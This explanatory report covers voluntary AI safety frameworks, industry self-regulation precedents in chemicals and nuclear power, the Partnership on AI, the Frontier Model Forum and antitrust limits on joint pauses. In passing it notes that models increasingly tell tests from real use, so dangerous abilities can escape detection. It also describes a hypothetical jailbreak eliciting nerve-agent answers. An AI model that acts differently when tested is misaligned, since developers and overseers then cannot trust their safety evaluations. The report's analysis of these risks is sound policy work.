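# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and self-governance: why they arose and what limits their reach

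## What voluntary AI safety commitments are, and who makes them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that develop artificial intelligence about how they will test their models, guard against severe harm and report what they find. Some are short documents that accompany a single model. Others are policies that cover every advanced model a company trains, or declarations that chief executives sign alongside heads of government. A few legislatures have begun to turn parts of these promises into law, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review on which more than 100 experts advised. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) that the United States has decided to stay with self-regulation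 for now.

The promises therefore matter more than their legal status suggests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies. Rost rated the institutional design of the voluntary commitments the weakest of the six, but included them because in practice they govern the most capable AI systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, but the reason for including the commitments does not depend on the ratings.

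### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Firms that only build products on top of these companies' models are not frontier developers.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company was not legally required to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. In May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their plans for managing severe risks.

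A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and which safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then.

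Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An if-then commitment attaches an action to the threshold, in the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". In Bengio and colleagues' example, if a model can meaningfully assist novices with weapons of the kinds just listed, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. The developer tests the model, usually before release and often during training, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model comes close,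 the developer applies the safeguards. If they are not ready, it holds back the release or, under the stricter versions, halts development. Nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained conditions for holding back deployment, and eight for halting development.

An if-then commitment takes effect only when its condition is met, and the developer normally decides whether it has been. The tests are also uncertain. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

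The last term, which comes from the social sciences, describes a situation in which everyone would gain from restraint but each loses by showing it alone. If every frontier developer spent three more months on testing, none would fall behind, but a developer that did so alone might lose its customers to a faster rival. Developers could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that it could breach antitrust law unless the US government grants a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (2026).

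### Four kinds of instrument

Developers make voluntary safety commitments in four forms: documents about a single model, company-wide frameworks, industry bodies and pledges to governments. The political theorist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Rost applies, provides a useful test for each. It requires that outsiders can see what a company does, and that a competent body can demand reasons for it and impose consequences.

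Developers write model cards and system cards to describe individual models. A model card briefly states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card, its longer successor, also reports safety tests and safeguards for a deployed system. The developer chooses which results to include in both. No outside body is responsible for checking them, although researchers who can use the model may rerun a test and publish a different result. A developer that publishes late or leaves something out can expect only criticism, unless a law such as the European Union's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53 requires the information.

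A safety framework applies across a whole company. The developer writes it and can revise it, and all twelve frameworks in the 2025 comparison provide for revision. All twelve also provide for some oversight, for example by a board or an outside party. However, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits, no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and little public information that outsiders could use to judge compliance. A company that breaks its own framework mostly decides the consequences itself.

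Industry bodies are organisations that rival companies set up together, such as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. The members write or approve the rules, and how strongly the body can check compliance depends on the powers they give it. The newest plan, for a standards body, is more ambitious. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the intended model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA has stronger backing than the planned body would, since it can fine or expel firms because US law obliges most brokers to belong and a federal agency supervises it. The three companies intend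 to launch theirs without government oversight, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

Officials as well as companies back pledges made to governments, so these pledges come with more ceremony and sometimes a timetable. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026), six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Each company hires its own auditor. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the White House announced dates for these steps in December, the first being 31 December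 2026. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), LaCasse described the deadlines as binding but said nobody knows what, if anything, happens to a company that misses one.

Other pledges are less demanding. King Charles III convened the meeting that led to the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. Ditchley (2026), the British foundation that drafted the principles, says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

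### How a promise differs from a law, a standard and a contract

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or a court can punish violations. Voluntary commitments and law can overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so what began as a voluntary promise is now a legal duty for those companies. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but signatories use it to meet their legal obligations under the AI Act.

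Technical standards are often voluntary too, but a standards organisation writes them, every adopter works from the same text, and an outside certifier can test whether a company conforms. Safety frameworks have no common text. Developers define their thresholds differently and test at different intervals, so it is hard to compare how well they keep their promises.

A citizen who relied on a developer's framework would struggle to enforce it, because a promise to the public at large usually doesn't give anyone the right to sue that a contract would.

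### How a voluntary promise can still bind

Reputation is the most familiar constraint. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Wildeford argues that a company that makes a public promise knows that governments and citizens are watching, and that backsliding may bring public anger and then regulation. Wildeford concedes that this threat works only while somebody keeps watching.

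A company's own staff may watch it more closely than anyone outside, and Google's record shows both their influence and its limits. After employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US military, Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. A $1.2 billion contract with Israel followed in 2021, and workers who protested against it lost their jobs. In early 2025 Google withdrew the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Staff can also tell outsiders when a company breaks a commitment, and in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, governments undertook to offer them confidential channels for doing so.

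Investors have narrower grounds for holding a company to its safety commitments. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about matters important to an investment, and a false claim about safeguards could violate it. But investors also want growth, so their pressure can just as easily discourage a company from keeping its commitments.

The US Federal Trade Commission can protect customers by acting against deceptive commercial practices, and it has treated broken promises as deception. In 2011, Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had deceived users by failing to keep its privacy promises. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises a safeguard and does not use it.

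Voluntary commitments can also affect companies that never made them. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, points out that a voluntary practice may become common enough to count as reasonable care. A developer that ignored the practice could then be held liable for the resulting harm.

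All these constraints work only if a promise is specific enough to be broken, and many promises are not. xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize". In the Paris Declaration, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company has a reason to word its commitments vaguely if it expects others to hold it to them.

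### Outline, 2016 to December 2026

- 2016: Technology companies found the Partnership on AI.
- 2018: Google promises not to develop AI for weapons.
- 2019: Researchers publish the proposal for model cards.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases a system card with its model GPT-4.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- July 2023: Four developers announce the Frontier Model Forum.
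- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies make safety pledges of their own.
- February 2025: Several more developers publish frameworks around the Paris summit.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
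- February 2026: Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause.
- August and September 2026: OpenAI pauses parts of its model training.
- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
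- 3 December 2026: The White House announces the accord's first deadlines.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

### The question behind the cases

These promises may have taken their current form because governments did not regulate, because rivals compete, or both. The reason affects what to expect when a promise becomes hard to keep, and whether a law would change that.

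Voluntary commitments have four possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same company. Developers may be writing rules for themselves because no legislature has written any. Competition may limit what a company promises to what it can do without falling behind rivals that promise less. Some promises may be meant to prevent, delay or shape binding rules. And a developer may hope to raise the industry's standard by adopting a practice first, so that others come under pressure to follow.

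## Earlier cases: self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Long before AI developers, American chemical companies and nuclear utilities tried to regulate their own safety, in both cases after an accident at a single plant. The chemical programme, Responsible Care, did not make its members cut pollution faster than other firms. The nuclear programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Both industries already had regulators and reason to fear tougher rules, but the utilities of the time hardly competed with one another, unlike the chemical companies.

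### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed in 1985 at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The damage to public trust spread well beyond Union Carbide. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to rescue its reputation.

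The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

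Enforcement was mild. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, since they often prevent competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement. Amodei has pointed to a similar obstacle to an agreement among AI developers to slow down.

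### Adverse selection and free riding

A programme that cannot keep bad firms out may attract them, a problem economists call adverse selection. If outsiders can't tell which members are clean, membership is worth most to the heaviest polluters. A polluter facing a lawsuit can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, while a clean firm has less need of that protection.

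Free riding is a problem even among firms that joined with good intentions. If one of the association's roughly 180 members spends a million dollars on cleaner equipment, it pays the whole bill, but all the members share the improvement in the industry's reputation, even those that spend nothing. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one firm's failure also harms the others, because the public often blames the whole industry. A giant such as Du Pont may still find the spending worthwhile, because its own reputation makes up so much of the industry's.

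Some scholars thought a programme could overcome these problems without penalties. Chief executives might shame laggards in private meetings, companies might adopt new values, and engineers might share techniques that cut both costs and pollution. If so, the worst performers should have improved most after they joined.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which US factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that ran about a third of the facilities.

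King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals, because adding up pounds alone would have counted a pound of food colouring the same as a pound of war gas. The weight is w = 1/RQ, where RQ is the number of pounds at which an accidental release must be reported under federal law. A pound of arsenic has a weight of 1 and a pound of isopropyl alcohol a weight of 1/5,000. A facility's total, E, is the sum of each chemical's weight multiplied by the pounds emitted. They then estimated E*, the predicted emissions for a facility of that size in that narrow branch of the industry in that year. The difference, E − E*, shows whether the facility is dirtier or cleaner than its peers, and a fall in this score from one year to the next counts as improvement.

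Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. Larger and better-known companies also joined more often, so shielding a poor record from criticism was not the only motive. Companies that joined later looked much like existing members, so the membership did not get steadily worse.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The firm-level gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time. That stricter test relied entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

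Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and neighbours towards those companies. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the overall decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

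One weakness of these results is that members chose to join. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at what was happening at a company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Differences in membership caused by such pressure therefore allow a fairer test of the programme.

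In the test, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant cut its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounts to about four years of progress. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution relative to the number of employees, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. No version found that the programme made the average member's plant cleaner. One possible reason for the increase is that membership relieved companies of outside pressure, so they made less effort.

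### What outside certification added

The association first attempted verification in 1996, through voluntary peer review. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, not how much it emitted or whether it broke the law. In 2002 the association announced a larger reform, which Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor to inspect its headquarters and some of its facilities. The first round was due by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

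The auditors had little measurable effect. The published version of that study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change. Among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, certification made no statistically discernible difference to emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

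The most likely explanation is that auditors passed any company with a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them, however much pollution the goals allowed. Certifying systems instead of results is not always useless, however. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, does the same, and the two most systematic studies cited by Vidovic and colleagues found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. Those facilities had sought certification themselves, whereas Responsible Care imposed it on every member, including reluctant ones.

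The programme may have done better on accidents in its early years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that participation reduced accidents. An explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while a slow reduction in emissions attracts little notice, so members had more reason to prevent explosions than to cut emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body, so the industry had protected its shared reputation without making members cut pollution faster.

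### How the nuclear institute worked

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the chief executives of the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they feared that another serious accident, at anyone's plant, could turn the public and the government against nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this predicament, and he treats the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation.

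The institute evaluates plants against written standards for safe operation. About every two years, it sends each site a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work and reports any problems to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. A utility can't easily mislead people who do the same job elsewhere, and those visitors also take ideas back to their own plants.

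After the visit, the institute grades the plant. It keeps the grades and reports from the public, which makes staff more willing to speak openly but leaves outsiders unable to judge how strict the institute is. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, however, chief executives attend a closed session at a yearly conference where the institute ranks the performers from best to worst. Those at the bottom have to face colleagues whose businesses depend on their plants.

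A poor grade can also cost a utility money. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the institute's assessments when it sets premiums. If a badly run reactor has an expensive accident, the other owners help pay for it, so they have a financial as well as a reputational reason to want its problems fixed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stands behind the institute. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute cannot shut down a plant itself, but it can tell the commission about a utility that refuses to improve. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had given the commission its own assessment twice. The commission carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat may have worked mostly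 without being used, because a chief executive who knew of it had good reason to settle matters with the institute first.

The Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, thought the commission was less fearsome. Its 1996 report, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, accused the commission of giving in to the industry and quoted one of its officials, who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The group chose its quotations to make a case, but they raise a difficulty for Rees's account, because a regulator that relies heavily on the industry's own inspectors may gradually lose the will, or the knowledge, to overrule them.

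### How good the nuclear evidence is

American reactors ran much better after 1979. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and almost 90 per cent in 2000, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. Reliability and safety are different, but many of the faults that force a reactor to stop are also safety problems.

It is much harder to say how much of this the institute caused. In the chemical industry, researchers could compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that almost all firms in a concentrated industry typically adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify. Nuclear power had this problem, since every utility with a reactor joined the institute. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained experience with plants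 that were then fairly new. Meltdowns are also so rare that their absence is only weak evidence of the institute's effect.

Years of visits by the institute and the commission also failed to reveal at least one serious problem, a deep cavity that leaking acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002. Rees's case for the institute depends more on a close account of how utilities came to behave than on a measured effect, while the case against Responsible Care rests on data from thousands of plants.

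### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Even companies that care little about a shared reputation may restrain themselves to keep citizens from seeking a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens who want a law must find allies, inform themselves and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect the law to be worth the trouble.

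A simplified example shows how this helps companies. Suppose a pollution law would be worth $30 million to local residents, and campaigning for it would cost them $10 million. They would campaign because they would come out $20 million ahead. If companies first make voluntary cuts worth $21 million to the residents, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. In general, if the law is worth L and the campaign costs C, companies need to offer cuts worth slightly more than L − C. Residents get most of what they wanted without a campaign, and companies avoid the most demanding part of the law.

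This works only if the threat is credible. If the campaign cost $25 million instead, voluntary cuts worth a little over $5 million would be enough to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data on toxic releases, using membership in conservation groups to measure how credible the threat of regulation was. Where membership increased, companies reduced their releases. The measure is imperfect because members may also pressure companies directly, through boycotts or complaints. But the finding is consistent with Lenox's view that public pressure drove much of the chemical industry's improvement.

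According to Vidovic and colleagues, the chemical association launched Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter rules after Bhopal. If the association meant to prevent those rules, it did not succeed for long. Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Companies began to distance themselves from the programme, which by then added little to what the law already required.

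### A checklist from the two industries

Five conditions help to explain why the two programmes turned out differently.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Yes | Yes |
| Do informed people inspect members? | Not by requirement until 2005, and then only their management systems | Yes, at every plant |
| Does poor performance bring a penalty? | Expulsion was possible but never used | A low rank among peers and dearer insurance |
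| Can a regulator step in behind the programme? | Agencies enforced the law, not the codes | Yes, and it could close a plant |
| Do members compete with one another? | Yes | Hardly, at the time |

Shared reputation gave both industries a reason to organise, so it can't explain the difference in results. King and Lenox add that a trade association can defend a reputation by trying to change public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. A fishing community that depletes its own waters doesn't have that option.

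Inspection looks necessary but not sufficient. The chemical association introduced outside auditors in 2005 but changed little else, and neither emissions nor accidents changed measurably. King and Lenox had proposed going further by letting "informed outsiders" who know the industry but do not compete in it impose penalties. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names a similar combination of impartial checks and outside coercion, which can come from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He also thinks successful programmes need a forum where members can revise the rules.

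We cannot tell from two industries which condition matters most, because the nuclear institute had nearly all of them at once. But weak competition may have made the other conditions easier to achieve. Most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, and state commissions generally let them charge customers enough to recover approved costs. A utility could spend more on safety without losing customers to a cheaper neighbour, and send its best engineers to help that neighbour without strengthening a rival. A chemical company that did either might have lost sales.

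## Industry bodies: the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The two best-known industry bodies in AI have much less power over their members than the nuclear institute had over utilities. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brings technology companies together with charities, universities and media organisations to write guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, admits only developers of advanced models and helps them warn one another about dangers. Neither body inspects its members or punishes them for poor safety. Their member companies are also rivals, as the chemical companies were, so competition law limits what they can agree to.

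### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies provided the initial funding, and charitable foundations later added grants. The founders promised half the board seats to people from outside the companies and said the Partnership would not lobby governments. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Baidu became the first Chinese company to join, in October 2018, but left in 2020, leaving the Partnership without a large Chinese developer.

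The Partnership can bring members together, commission research and publish advice, but it can't order a company to change a product. One example of its advice is its guidance on foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The Partnership released a draft in London on 24 October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Civil society groups and academics had worked on it with experts from Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to its press release (Partnership on AI, 2023).

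A developer uses the Partnership's website to describe how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, then receives a list of recommended practices tailored to that model, according to the OECD's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. For example, a company that wants to offer a frontier model through its own app should test the model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test it too, publish its limits and give instructions to businesses that will build on it. After release, the company should monitor use, report incidents and have a plan for withdrawing the model. The list also covers matters that most safety frameworks leave out, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data.

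For the most advanced models, the 2023 draft recommended that developers start with restricted access rather than let anyone download the model. A company can block a user of its own app but can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extended the advice to companies that handle a model after its developer, including those that adapt it, host it or build applications with it. This matters most for openly downloadable models, because those companies may be the only ones still able to apply a safeguard.

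A developer that ignores the Partnership's guidance faces no penalty. It doesn't have to report which practices it follows, and the Partnership doesn't check. Even Responsible Care required a yearly self-assessment. The Partnership's later work has also been advisory. In 2025 it recommended closer monitoring of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, where their mistakes would be serious or hard to undo.

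### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it described ethical principles as only a first step and said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also thought members disagreed too much to produce anything useful to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support such a ban.

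The Partnership could hardly have taken a side on facial recognition without losing members. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported efforts to ban it. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition and took no position on its use. It did oppose algorithms that help judges decide whom to hold before trial, but those were not an important business for its founders. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, so public anger is a more likely cause than anything the Partnership did.

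Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, which the Partnership oversaw. She said its work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

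Her reply is better evidence that companies took part than that they changed their products, and outsiders could not check its claims about unnamed companies. But one resignation doesn't prove that the Partnership had no influence. An organisation committed to bans was bound to be uncomfortable in a body that works by consensus, and Access Now acknowledged that the Partnership's publications could not match its own positions.

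### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after making their first safety commitments to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company and the Chinese developers had still not joined.

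The Forum's three tasks are to identify good practices, support research and help members share information. Its staff and members' experts publish short technical papers called issue briefs. Briefs from early 2025 cover how to set thresholds in safety frameworks and how to report tests of a model's biological abilities. Shared methods could make frameworks easier to compare, though each member can still set its own thresholds. In October 2023, the Forum created the AI Safety Fund to pay independent researchers, with more than $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists. The sum is small for the industry, since training a single leading model already cost more.

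The Forum's most distinctive achievement is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can exchange:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards;
- threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
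- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Suppose a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak that makes the company's model answer questions about nerve agents. The same wording may well work on a rival's model. If the first company keeps quiet, the rival may learn about the problem only after someone has exploited it. Under the agreement, the first company can warn the rival's researchers, who can fix their model before the jailbreak becomes widely known.

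The Forum had tried this informally before the agreement existed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. Turning that into a regular arrangement took about a year, because the members' experts and lawyers had to decide what to exchange and how to protect the companies legally. In a later *Progress Update*, the Forum said members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders can't compare this with what the companies withheld. Sharing is also voluntary, and a company that receives a warning doesn't have to delay a model.

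### A broad forum and a club of competitors

The Partnership is too broad for sharing secrets, because no company would describe an unrepaired flaw in its model to more than 100 organisations, some of which campaign against it. The Forum's six members make similar products and have signed an agreement, so they can talk much more freely, and their engineers can use what they hear the same day. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that by 2024 the Forum's members had published more evidence of keeping their White House commitments than any other signatories.

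But nobody in the Forum represents the people whom a model might harm. The six members may agree on something that suits them all, and the Forum has no member like Access Now that might resign in protest. Safety and commercial advantage can also be hard to separate. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their technology. This work may improve security, but it also protects the three companies' sales.

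A closed group can also leave outsiders exposed. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a powerful model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. An article in ProMarket warned that these 40 or so companies could make their products safe before their rivals could, and that courts might see this as a joint refusal to deal with competitors. The Forum's warnings raise a milder version of the problem because the agreement covers only members, even though a small developer's users may face the same jailbreak as OpenAI's.

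### What rivals may lawfully agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means that a company can't defend one by arguing that it was a good idea.

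Sharing safety information is usually lawful because every company still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, took this view of cybersecurity in a 2014 policy statement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical information, such as signs of an attack, and not prices, costs or business plans. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting exchanges of such information from antitrust liability. A jailbreak is similar enough to a software flaw that the same reasoning should apply.

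The risk grows when companies discuss unreleased products. If a developer learns that its closest rival won't have a comparable model until spring, it can safely delay its own or charge more for the old one. The Forum's "capabilities of concern" category comes closest to this problem, because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how advanced it is. A narrow agreement and careful lawyers reduce the risk but can't remove it.

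### Why a joint pause may be illegal

An agreement to stop work is legally much riskier than an agreement to share warnings. The legal researcher Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell products. A court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore as illegal per se, whatever the companies' motives.

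Felstead tests this on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the other developers, which stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and look for a remedy, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety conditions.

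The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. There is no agreement to prosecute if each company decides on its own whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, but a signed pact risks falling under antitrust law's per se rule. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

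A developer will pause only if it knows that its rivals have paused too, so it wants written terms, inspections and consequences for cheating. These safeguards also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court. Antitrust law therefore makes the collective action problem harder to solve and pushes developers towards promises that each can make, and withdraw, alone.

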